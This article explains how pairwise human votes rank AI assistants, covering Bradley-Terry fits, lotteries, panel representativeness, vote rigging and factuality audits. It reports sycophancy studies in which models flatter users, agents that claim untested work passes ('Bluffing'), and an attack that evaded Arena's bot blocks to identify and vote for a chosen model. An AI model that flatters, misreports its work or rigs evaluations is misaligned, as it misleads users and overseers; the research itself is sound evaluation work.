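A ranking implies that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Group preferences can violate this even when each rater's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the assistants A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A Bradley-Terry fit would give all three assistants the same strength and predict an even split for every pair, when each actual split is two to one.

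Khalaf and colleagues use an invented example with two language groups. Among English speakers, Model 1 beats Models 2 and 3, and Model 2 beats Model 3, all by 80 per cent to 20. Spanish speakers agree about two of the pairs but prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by the same margin, so their preferences form a cycle. If 49 per cent of voters speak English, Model 3 narrowly beats Model 1 in the combined vote. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit would still rank Model 3 last and predict that it loses to Model 1 about 69 per cent of the time.

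An assistant that beats every rival head to head can still fail to rank first. Suppose A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, while B beats C by 90 to 10. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, B has the most wins overall, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks it first. That ranking may suit a buyer who wants the assistant that does best against the whole field, but it would mislead someone choosing between A and B.

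Real votes contain hints of these problems. In Chiang and colleagues' early data, Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral, Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1. But each winner got only 51 or 52 per cent of the votes, and each pair had between 351 and 869 votes, so the cycle could easily be due to chance.

The same data contain a larger mismatch. GPT-4 and Mistral Medium split their head-to-head votes evenly and did about equally badly against GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 won 59 per cent of its votes against Claude 2.1, while Mistral Medium won only 50 per cent. If a single strength score per model were enough to explain the win rates, a mismatch that large would occur by chance in roughly one trio of models in a hundred. The table's 12 models form 220 trios, so we should expect a couple of such cases. The evidence that language groups disagree is stronger than the evidence that the overall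 votes form cycles.

### Replacing the ranking with a lottery

Khalaf and colleagues consider replacing the ranking with a maximal lottery, an older idea from voting theory. A maximal lottery gives each assistant a probability, so that an assistant drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent. If one assistant beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. If three assistants form a symmetrical cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each gets a third. Adding copies of an assistant only divides its probability among the copies, whereas in a Bradley-Terry ranking it can change the order of the other assistants.

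The probabilities can change abruptly, though. In the invented example with 49 per cent English speakers, the lottery gives Models 1 and 3 about 49.5 per cent each and Model 2 the remaining 1 per cent. With 51 per cent English speakers, Model 1's probability rises to 100 per cent.

To reduce this sensitivity, Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the win rate under the least favourable mix of groups. On Arena's votes, divided into four language groups, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery had a higher win rate for the worst-served groups and a modestly lower one for the best-served. The gap between performance on the votes used for fitting and on those held back fell from about 6 per cent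 to 2.

Few people want a randomly chosen assistant, so the set of models with nonzero probability is more useful than a random draw from it. A developer could offer several of these models to different users. The method still depends on which groups the researchers can identify, and the only group information in Arena's public data is the prompt's language. The method also combines preferences, so an answer that misleads every group would do well in a lottery too.

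### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues examined how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Checking every subset of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculated the whole ranking to confirm the change.

Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have the greatest influence on a Bradley-Terry fit. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

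Ranking by confidence intervals made the results more stable, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place. By contrast, displacing the leader on MT-Bench, a smaller test, required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert raters and carefully designed questions may explain its stability. MT-Bench also compared only six models, and rankings are generally harder to overturn when the gaps between scores are large.

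Sports rankings can be fragile in the same way. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in an NBA ranking. But the researchers searched for the most damaging votes, so their finding does not show that ordinary sampling variation would usually change the leader. When they removed 1 per cent of the Arena votes at random, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials.

The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and the votes gave almost no evidence of which was better. Ranking them first and second presented this near-tie as a definite order. Rankings can also depend on how they are calculated. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which four ranking methods gave different results on the same votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that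 developers can also exploit the noise by entering many near-copies of a model.

### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, though most models receive more. If all 1,000 were decided votes against one evenly matched opponent, the margin of error would be about 22 rating points either way.

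Arena usually gives public models equal chances of appearing but shows new and leading ones more often. It reweights the votes to keep this from affecting the scores. In the version Chiang and colleagues describe, each vote is weighted by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. Arena calls the resulting scores "unbiased" however it samples the models, but that claim covers only the choice of pairs, not biases in the raters or their prompts.

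Before fitting the strengths, Arena removes some votes, including those from visitors with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues tested an early filter on 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. With a strict threshold for flagging, the filter caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. With a looser threshold, it caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight.

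The Bradley-Terry fit also adjusts for style and, since May 2026, for two biases in a new source of votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site had begun turning 10 per cent of ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, which is direct evidence of position bias among human voters. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for each bias with an extra term in the fit.

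Chiang and colleagues calculated margins of error using "sandwich" standard errors, which estimate the noise from how far the votes depart from the model's predictions. With enough votes, these remain valid even if Bradley-Terry is only an approximation. In simulations, the intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should. But the simulated votes were independent and followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the test could not have revealed a problem with clustering. When LMArena released its current ranking code in December 2025, it said it had replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula for calculating intervals.

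Since November 2025, Arena has given each model a unique rank based on its score, along with a rank spread based on the confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. Three invented models show how this works:

| Model | Interval in points | Rank spread |
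|---|---|---|
| P | 1,494–1,506 | 1–2 |
| Q | 1,489–1,505 | 1–3 |
| R | 1,480–1,490 | 2–3 |

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. P and R are therefore tied because both could be second, even though P's whole interval lies above R's. The rule is also cautious because two models with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly. For example, two models 12 points apart, each with a margin of 7 points, have overlapping intervals. But if their errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points, so the gap is statistically significant. Comparing two particular models requires an interval for the difference between them.

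If 427 models each have a separate 95 per cent interval, about 21 of the intervals can be expected to miss the true score by chance. Chiang and colleagues therefore also calculated wider intervals designed to contain all the true scores at once. Using these intervals and 213,576 votes, they ranked GPT-4 Turbo clearly first but could place one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo only between 15th and 29th.

### Errors outside the interval

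Arena's intervals cover the uncertainty from a limited number of votes, but not the effect of a change in the prompts. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time on coding prompts and 48 per cent on all others. If coding grows from 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, A's overall win rate rises from 51.6 to 52.8 per cent, although neither assistant has changed. That is a gain of about 8 points on Arena's rating scale. Thousands of votes before the change could have produced an interval of plus or minus 5 points, and the new value would lie outside it.

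Arena has documented such changes. The comparisons it added in May 2026 had longer, harder prompts and more coding, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it included older votes of this kind. It also marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, because its score may change once the public has access.

The intervals also don't account for mistakes that voters share or for differences between voters and everyone else, and collecting more votes doesn't reduce either problem. Arena's adjustments remove only the biases it has identified and measured. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models.

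## Whose preferences does the panel represent?

Food researchers choose their raters to suit the question. Trained assessors, who have practised detecting and naming particular tastes, judge whether two samples differ and how. Untrained people from the product's intended market say which one they like. In its 1983 standard for paired tests, ISO asked for at least 7 experts or 20 qualified assessors to judge which sample had more of a quality such as sweetness. To find out which sample people preferred, it asked for at least 30 untrained people, and if possible one or several hundred.

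One of the standard's worked examples shows why the panels aren't interchangeable. Thirty qualified assessors compare two drinks, and 18 call one of them sweeter, which is too close to an even split to count as a difference. The organiser then recodes the drinks and serves them to 30 untrained people, and a statistically significant 22 prefer one drink over the other. People can evidently have a clear preference between two drinks even when qualified assessors can't establish that one is sweeter.

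Those panel sizes no longer apply. The current edition, ISO (2005), which ISO reconfirmed in September 2023, covers only tests of perceptible qualities. It lets the organiser work out the panel size from the difference worth detecting and the acceptable risk of error. Preference tests come under a separate standard, ISO (2014), which sets a minimum of 60 people, or 100 if the organiser can't calculate a suitable number. Each subgroup that the organiser wants to analyse separately also needs 60.

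ISO excludes trained people from these preference tests because they probably differ systematically from the target population. It advises against using the manufacturer's own staff, who may recognise the product and favour it. It also recommends waiting at least three months before the same person tests the same product again, so that nobody becomes a professional consumer. Many regular voters on a chatbot comparison site would not meet this last recommendation, because they judge the same assistants more than once in an afternoon.

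### Users, experts and safety specialists

For chatbots, the equivalent rule is to ask users which answer they like, subject experts which is correct, and safety specialists which could do harm. In the ibuprofen example, a patient can judge which answer was easier to follow and a pharmacist which was true. The pharmacist is a poor judge of how readable an answer is for patients, because someone who already knows about kidney strain may easily read a paragraph that most patients would give up on.

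Some questions fall between the two groups. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place rating tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often a name appears in a document is at the objective end, where any disagreement means someone made a mistake. Deciding whether a remark is sexist is at the subjective end, where people draw on their own beliefs and experience. Disagreement on subjective tasks contains information about the population, which researchers lose if they keep only the majority's label.

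Training can make raters' judgments worse on subjective questions. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who wanted coders to agree on how violent television programmes were. The coders agreed closely, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Safety specialists with a detailed rulebook could make the same kind of error when judging whether answers are offensive. Their judgments are more trustworthy on questions such as whether a set of instructions would help someone make a poison.

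### Three ways to fill a panel

| Panel | Recruitment | Incentive | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors | Anyone who finds the site and votes | Free access to models, curiosity | People who don't seek out AI tools; the site's public data don't show who voted |
| Paid crowdworkers with instructions | A developer or contractor selects them | Pay, and keeping the work | What users would care about without the instructions |
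| Stratified sample | Quotas for chosen groups | Pay | Traits without a quota; people who never join paid panels |

More votes reduce random error, but they make the panel more representative only if they come from the kinds of people it lacked. LMArena, however, told visitors that the more they voted, the more "reliable and representative" its leaderboard would become.

Suppose that AI enthusiasts prefer assistant A 65 per cent of the time and everyone else prefers it 40 per cent of the time. If enthusiasts cast 80 per cent of the votes on a site, A wins 60 per cent of the vote. But if enthusiasts are 10 per cent of the public, the public as a whole would prefer A 42.5 per cent of the time. Another million votes from the same mix of visitors would still give A about 60 per cent.

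Paid panels have a different problem because their raters follow instructions. If a developer tells raters to reward caution, a cautious assistant will win, and the result reflects the developer's priorities as well as the raters'. That result is useful for checking whether an assistant follows a policy, but it is weaker evidence that the public wants the policy.

Recruiting a varied panel brings in more views but doesn't make the panel representative. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues gathered ratings for the PRISM dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries, which captures views that a British or American panel would miss. But that averages only 20 people per country, far too few to estimate what people in any one country prefer.

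### HUMAINE: 23,404 people in 22 groups

The HUMAINE study is the most thorough attempt so far to find out how much the choice of panel matters. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people, with quotas for 22 groups in the United States and Britain: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three political affiliations in the United States, and five in Britain. People could take part once for each group they belonged to, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 could enter three times and be paid each time.

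Each group had its own tournament. Software chose the pairs whose results were hardest to predict, because votes on those pairs would provide the most information. The median conversation lasted six turns, twice the required minimum. The median task took about 15 minutes, far longer than most people would spend on a casual vote.

The researchers then pooled all the comparisons in one statistical model. For a given rater, an assistant's strength is

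overall strength + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment)/√3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three adjustments no larger than a single one could plausibly have. The model is hierarchical, so it estimates how much groups differ in general and uses this to limit the estimate for each group. If a few older raters strongly prefer one assistant, the model shrinks that group's adjustment towards zero until more votes support it.

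The last step is to weight the groups to match census data. Suppose an assistant wins 60 per cent of its comparisons among young raters, 50 per cent among middle-aged raters and 40 per cent among old raters. If the panel has equal numbers of each, the assistant wins 50 per cent overall. If the results are weighted to a population that is 25 per cent young, 30 per cent middle-aged and 45 per cent old, it wins 48 per cent.

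Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best-liked. The rankings varied considerably with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Ratings collected on a website with mostly young visitors would therefore overstate its popularity with the public as a whole.

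A shift of 2.8 places can reflect a small difference in preference, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a slight change in score could move one past several others. But this would affect all three comparisons, so age probably matters more than politics or ethnicity here. The age effect is also a problem for Arena, whose public data can't be reweighted in the same way because they don't record voters' ages.

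Census weights correct the share of older people in the sample, but not how those people differ from others their age. A 70-year-old who does paid studies online is probably more at ease with computers than most 70-year-olds. The study had no quotas for gender, education or income. Petrova and colleagues also describe the political weights as census data, although neither country's census includes a question about party.

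The model assumes the adjustments can be added together, so that being older shifts a Conservative's preferences as much as a Labour supporter's. The researchers checked this assumption using tie rates and found it held well for age and politics in the United States but less well for most other combinations. Some British combinations had very few observations, with only 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK.

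Prolific, which employs all three authors, sells access to panels like this one, so it benefits if AI developers conclude that volunteers on a website aren't enough. That is a reason to want an independent replication. But Prolific has released the data, so other researchers can check the age result.

### Two blocs behind one percentage

Suppose a panel prefers assistant A to assistant B in 60 per cent of comparisons. Each person might choose A six times in ten, or 60 per cent of people might always choose A and the other 40 per cent never choose it. Switching everyone to A would leave most people a little happier in the first case, but in the second it would give 40 per cent of them an assistant they like less every time they use it.

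Suppose 60 per cent of people always choose assistant A and the other 40 per cent always choose B. If each person votes once, A will get 60 votes in every hundred on average, just as it would if everyone merely leaned towards A and chose it 60 per cent of the time. Asking each person to vote twice would distinguish the two cases, which a larger sample would not. People who always choose the same assistant will do so again, while 48 per cent of people who merely lean will split their two votes. If only ten people who lean voted twice, the chance that none of them would split their votes is about one in 700.

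A third possibility is that A gives the better answer on 60 per cent of prompts and everyone agrees which prompts those are. To tell the three possibilities apart, researchers need votes from the same person on several prompts and from several people on the same prompt. The table gives the chance that two votes go to the same assistant.

| Source of the 60 per cent | One person, two prompts | Two people, one prompt |
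|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly to A | 52% | 52% |
| One bloc always picks A, the other always picks B | 100% | 52% |
| A is better on 60 per cent of prompts, and everyone can tell | 52% | 100% |

Real raters will fall between these extremes, and careless votes will make the two harder to tell apart. Ordinary agreement figures, which compare different people on one prompt, can't reveal blocs because, as the table shows, blocs and slight leanings both produce 52 per cent agreement.

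HUMAINE can show that older and younger people differ on average, but not whether people within an age group have mild leanings or belong to opposed camps. Its 119,890 judgements, at five per comparison, amount to about 24,000 comparisons, or barely one per participant. Arena has many repeat visitors, but it draws a new pair of models after each vote, so few people judge the same two models often enough to show this either.

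### English against the other languages

Researchers can look for blocs without repeated votes if they know something about the voters. Khalaf and colleagues did this by grouping Arena votes by prompt language. Two randomly drawn language groups disagreed 42 to 47 per cent of the time about the five most disputed pairs of models.

Those dramatic-sounding rates come from quite a coarse calculation. If groups casting a share s of a pair's votes favour one model and the remaining groups favour the other, the published rate is 2s(1 − s), which cannot exceed 50 per cent. For Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, the data contain 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. English speakers favoured Claude and the other three groups favoured Gemini, so s is 54/86 and the rate is 47 per cent. The rate would be the same whether each group favoured its model by a single vote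 or by a wide margin.

With five votes, a majority can easily happen by chance. If two models were equally popular in every language, the three smaller groups would all come out opposite to English about one time in eight. Four of the five most disputed pairs show that pattern, but Khalaf and colleagues picked them from the 253 possible pairs of 23 models, so the reversal in any one of them is weak evidence of a real disagreement. They also found that a mixture of models chosen with language groups in mind served the worst-off groups better on new votes, which is more convincing evidence.

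Even a real reversal in rankings between languages may be weak evidence that voters' values differ. Polish voters may prefer Gemini because it writes better Polish. To find out whether speakers of two languages want different things from an assistant, researchers would need the same bilingual people to judge answers in both languages.

### Careless and hostile votes

A panel can also include people who vote dishonestly or whose votes don't reflect any opinion about the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, altered a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes to test the effect of such voting. When they replaced 10 per cent of the votes with random ones, one of the three models they followed rose five places in the ranking, another fell five, and the third did not move.

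Random votes shouldn't favour any particular model, and these shifts seem to be mostly closely matched models trading places. One of the two models fell two places with 5 per cent random votes but finished five places above its original position with 10 per cent. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless, so the 10 per cent figure is an assumption.

Hostile votes are more dangerous than random ones because they all favour the same model. In the simulation, casting 10 per cent of votes for a chosen model raised one model from 36th to 29th and another from 21st to 17th. If a model would win half of its honest comparisons and a tenth of its votes come from people who always choose it, it wins 0.9 × 50 + 10 = 55 per cent, which adds about 35 points to its rating. Random votes at the same rate would only lower a 60 per cent win rate to 59 per cent.

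The attacker has to know which anonymous answer to vote for. Zhao and colleagues imagined a dishonest developer with full access to its own model. The developer checks whether the model would have given each word in an answer a high probability. If enough words pass, the answer probably came from that model. This test recognised 91 to 100 per cent of the target model's answers and correctly rejected 87 to 90 per cent of the others.

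On 13 October 2024 they also ran their program on the live site, where it got past two systems meant to block bots, submitted 100 prompts and voted on the answers. It voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the rankings. A fifth of the answers came from a family of models released two days later, presumably because the site was showing new models more often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that Arena told developers when testing began and under what alias their model would appear, which could make this kind of attack easier. The paper did not investigate whether anyone had carried out such an attack.

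At that time, Arena's defences included bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each network address, and a check for visitors with unusual voting patterns. Arena still removes such visitors' votes. Zhao and colleagues point out that a determined attacker can change addresses, or vote only on open-ended prompts, where any vote looks reasonable.

Paid panels make hostile voting harder because the organiser knows who is taking part, but payment also attracts people who want to finish quickly. HUMAINE's automatic monitor caught some of them and led to the removal of fewer than 1.6 per cent of participants. But it checked only what people typed, so someone could hold a sensible conversation and then vote at random without being detected.

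Filtering out raters who disagree with the rest is risky because careful raters can disagree about as much as careless ones. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to assess answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. On five qualities, including reasoning and organisation, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. A filter based on disagreement could also remove a group of raters who sincerely hold a minority view, making the panel look more united than the public is.

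Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the overall rankings that different users' votes imply, since people tend to agree more about models than about single answers. They also suggest asking voters for reasons. Showing voters the same pair again without telling them would also help, because a member of the 40 per cent bloc will usually repeat an unpopular choice, while someone clicking at random will repeat it only half the time. This wouldn't catch a hostile voter, who would also choose consistently.

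### Does the majority decide what counts as aligned?

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and had an honest, representative panel of the whole public, it wouldn't be obvious that the assistant the panel preferred was better aligned.

The case for giving the majority that authority is strongest on questions of value. No one is an expert on how blunt an assistant should be with someone who has had bad news, or on whether it should volunteer a political opinion. If the public doesn't decide, a company's unelected staff usually will. Kraus and Kroll argue that when people have to accept a system's decisions, as with a filter for toxic language, developers should train and test it on those people's judgements. A representative vote also gives a retired person who doesn't use Arena as much say as a young enthusiast.

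The argument fails on questions of fact. Ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys doesn't depend on how many people like the answer that denies it. Popularity and technical performance can also differ in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear favourite in HUMAINE but ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of technical tests.

A majority can also prefer something that harms people who have no vote. Landlords might like an assistant that helps them write advertisements that discourage tenants of a particular religion. A panel of landlords would represent the assistant's users perfectly but leave out the people it harms. Widening the panel to the whole public would include those tenants, but they may still be outvoted.

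It also matters which public the panel represents. HUMAINE's weights reflect the populations of the United States and Britain, but people use the same assistants in countries with very different views on religion, family and the state. Raters also choose after seeing two answers, without the weeks of argument that usually precede an election.

A majority therefore has a good claim to decide questions of style and many questions of value. Its claim is much weaker when the choice affects people outside the majority, and it has no claim to decide what is true. Even questions of style often don't need a majority decision, since an assistant can be brief with people who like brevity and thorough with those who don't. But it can't sensibly give different groups different answers about whether the drugs are safe together.

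Defining alignment by what people would want if fully informed means that a majority of raters can be wrong about which answer is better aligned. But it also lets anyone who loses a vote claim that the voters would have agreed with them had they known more. Researchers can test that claim by giving the missing facts to a random half of the panel. If raters who read a pharmacist's note switch to the answer that warns about kidneys, the original majority was relying on a mistake. If they read the note and still prefer the other answer, researchers have to take seriously that these raters may want something else.

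## Can raters see the things that alignment is about?

Without outside information, raters have only the text on the screen and what they already know. Their votes can therefore reflect an alignment property only if it leaves some trace in the text and they recognise it. Rudeness is easy to see and recognise. A false claim about a drug interaction is visible, but many raters won't know it is false, so a pharmacist's note pointing out the error can change their votes. If an assistant deletes a file and doesn't mention it, raters see no sign of the deletion.

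### Two million claims, checked by machine

In July 2026 Arena published an audit that compares its visitors' preferences with the factual accuracy of the answers. Arena sampled comparisons at random and split each answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that can be true or false on their own. It kept only claims that someone could check on the web, so it would check the US president's age but not whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents with search tools estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated those estimates against claims it had already verified. The answer with the higher average probability won on factuality, and a wider gap counted as a stronger win.

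The audit covered more than 2 million checkable claims, drawn from about 130,000 comparisons of ordinary text answers and 40,000 from a part of the site where models search the web before answering. Text answers averaged five claims each, of which 87 per cent were true, and search answers averaged nearly ten, of which 89 per cent were true. To check a typical pair of text answers, a visitor would have to look up ten claims and could expect one or two to be false, and few people will do that before voting on a free website.

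Arena reports only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores, and calls the two signals "largely orthogonal". If the correlation were 0.3, for example, the better liked of two randomly chosen models would also be the more factual about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Most of the best-liked models fell in the rankings as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's models and the Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. The history is more worrying for anyone who relies on votes, because preference scores rose for nearly every developer while only OpenAI's factuality improved steadily. Recent Grok models also became more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, from 2025.

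The correlation between models can be weak even if voters take truth into account. In 24 per cent of the text comparisons, neither answer contained a claim to check, so voters had to choose on some other basis. The correlation will also be weaker if the models on the leaderboard are all about equally accurate than if their accuracy varied more.

The factuality score is also a limited measure of honesty. If only one of the two answers makes checkable claims, Arena records a tie when those claims are true overall and a loss for that answer when they are false. An assistant that refuses to discuss ibuprofen would beat the brisk, false answer and draw with a fully accurate explanation. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* concedes that an answer with no claims is perfectly factual and completely useless. For this reason the combined ranking gives factuality a weight of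 only 25 per cent, and visitors have to switch it on. The same page describes the checking as very pedantic. A long, helpful answer that is 90 per cent true loses on factuality to a short one that is entirely true.

The audit also misses omissions, because Arena checks only the claims an answer makes. An answer that recommended 400 mg of ibuprofen with food but never mentioned lisinopril might contain no false statements.

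The verifiers are AI systems too. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, which is plausible for claims that a web search can settle. Calibration corrects for verifiers' average overconfidence, but they can still make errors on particular subjects or share a misconception with the models they check. AI judges also have known biases. In a separate study, Arena found that they chose their own responses 70 per cent more often than humans chose them. This bias is less likely to matter when a model looks up one claim than when it chooses the answer it prefers.

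### Confidence makes errors harder to spot

Hosking and colleagues, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), studied one reason voters miss false claims. They told language models to write answers in a more or less assertive style, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and compared those marks with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and were worse at spotting them in the more assertive answers.

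Raters may therefore favor an assertive answer for two reasons. Some like confidence for its own sake, and instructions to put accuracy first might reduce that preference. But confidence also stops raters from noticing errors that would have changed their votes, and such instructions won't help with errors they miss.

The honest answer is at a disadvantage in the ibuprofen example. In Answer B, the assistant admits that it doesn't know the user's age or kidney health, which gives the rater an obvious reason to doubt that answer. The rater has no such reason to doubt Answer A, even though it is the one that deserves doubt.

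### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. It is harder to detect than an ordinary error because the user, who is best placed to object, enjoys hearing it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined whether raters favored sycophantic answers in about 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. A language model labeled the features on which the two answers differed, and Sharma and colleagues then estimated how much each feature helped an answer win. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the strongest predictors of a win. Truthfulness also helped, so an assistant could gain votes through either quality.

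The same team tested what happens when the two conflict, using 266 common misconceptions. They compared sycophantic replies, which endorsed the misconception, with replies that corrected it. People usually preferred a helpful correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. A reward model used for Claude 2 was less reliable than people. It preferred the sycophantic reply to a bare correction about 95 per cent of the time, and to a correction with a helpful explanation in about 45 per cent of the hardest cases.

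Many people ask assistants about quarrels with partners, friends and colleagues. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers on such questions and found that the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often. When the researchers presented each side of a moral conflict in turn, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong 48 per cent of the time. The researchers also found that preference datasets reward this behaviour.

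A second paper by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), tested how people react to sycophancy. In one experiment, about 800 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In another, about 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set to do one or the other. In these conversations, the agreeable chatbot made people about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. People still rated the agreeable replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to use that chatbot again. A version published in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 people, reported the same pattern.

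Each person in those experiments dealt with only one kind of chatbot, so the results are not win rates. To estimate a win rate roughly, suppose the less agreeable reply averages 5 on a seven-point scale, the agreeable one averages 9 per cent more, and ratings of both have a standard deviation of 1.3. A randomly chosen rating of the agreeable reply would then be higher than one of the less agreeable reply about 60 per cent of the time. In a real side-by-side comparison, the lead could be smaller, because seeing a franker answer might alert the rater to the flattery, or larger, if the franker answer looked unkind by contrast.

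In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 participants. Given a choice, people preferred chatbots that validated their political views to chatbots that challenged them. The challenging chatbots were built to disagree, so some of that preference may have been a dislike of being argued with. But participants also judged the sycophantic chatbots to be unbiased and the challenging ones to be highly biased.

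That last result suggests that written criteria may not stop raters from rewarding flattery. A designer might ask raters which assistant was fairer or more honest instead of which they liked, but if people see agreement with themselves as fairness, they will vote much the same way. Extreme flattery can be obvious, as it was in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, but a slight lean towards the user's side is much easier to miss.

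### One conversation in a thousand

Suppose assistant A gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000 and is otherwise as good as its rival. Even if the rater spots the danger every time, and A would have won all of those conversations without the dangerous advice, the failures lower A's win rate by only 0.1 percentage points. If A would have won half of them, the drop is 0.05 points.

Near an even split, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in win rate equals about 0.7 points on Arena's rating scale. Reducing the margin of error on a win rate to that size takes about 960,000 independent votes. Even then, slightly neater list formatting could easily cancel out an effect that small.

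It takes far fewer conversations to see the failure once than to measure its effect on the win rate. If the failure occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations, the chance that n conversations contain no failure is 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995.

| Rate of severe failure | Most it can lower the win rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 point | 299 |
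| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 points | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points | 29,956 |

These figures assume that someone recognises each failure. If raters miss half of them, the figure in the second row rises to almost 6,000 conversations. Comparing two assistants takes even more, with roughly 23,500 conversations per assistant needed for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000.

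Arena is large enough to contain many such failures. Its text leaderboard has 9.2 million votes on 427 models, with two models in each vote, so the average model has appeared in about 43,000 comparisons. A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations would have failed about 43 times. Someone would have to read the conversations to find those cases, because they can't be identified from the win rate.

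Choosing which prompts to test helps much more than collecting more votes, because severe failures are rarely spread evenly across subjects. Suppose A fails in one conversation in 1,000, and all of its failures occur in the 1 per cent of conversations about drug doses. A then fails in a tenth of the conversations about drug doses. A tester who asks only about drug doses has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure within 29 conversations, about a hundredth of the number needed with random prompts.

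### What the agent did before it reported back

People increasingly use assistants as agents, which carry out a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line and then report back. Suppose two agents each repair a payroll program. One reports that it fixed the bug and that all 48 tests pass, but it never ran the tests. The other reports that it fixed the bug and that 46 of the 48 tests pass. A rater who reads only the reports will probably vote for the first.

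The evidence against the first agent is in the log of its actions, which is often far too long for a rater to read. Arena, which lets visitors use agents on its site, studied 128,244 agent sessions from a single week in 2026. The sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and in 8 per cent of them the model processed at least a million tokens in its final turn. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading.

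When a user's opening request had several parts, agents usually covered them all. When they fell short, they most often left one part incomplete. Less often, but with worse consequences, they presented incomplete work as finished, which Arena calls "Bluffing". The factuality audit wouldn't catch the payroll agent's false claim either. Arena gives almost the same example, an assistant that says it ran all the tests when it ran none. It classes this as a hallucination but leaves it outside the audit's scope, because no web page can confirm what happened in a particular session.

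### Ranking agents without a vote

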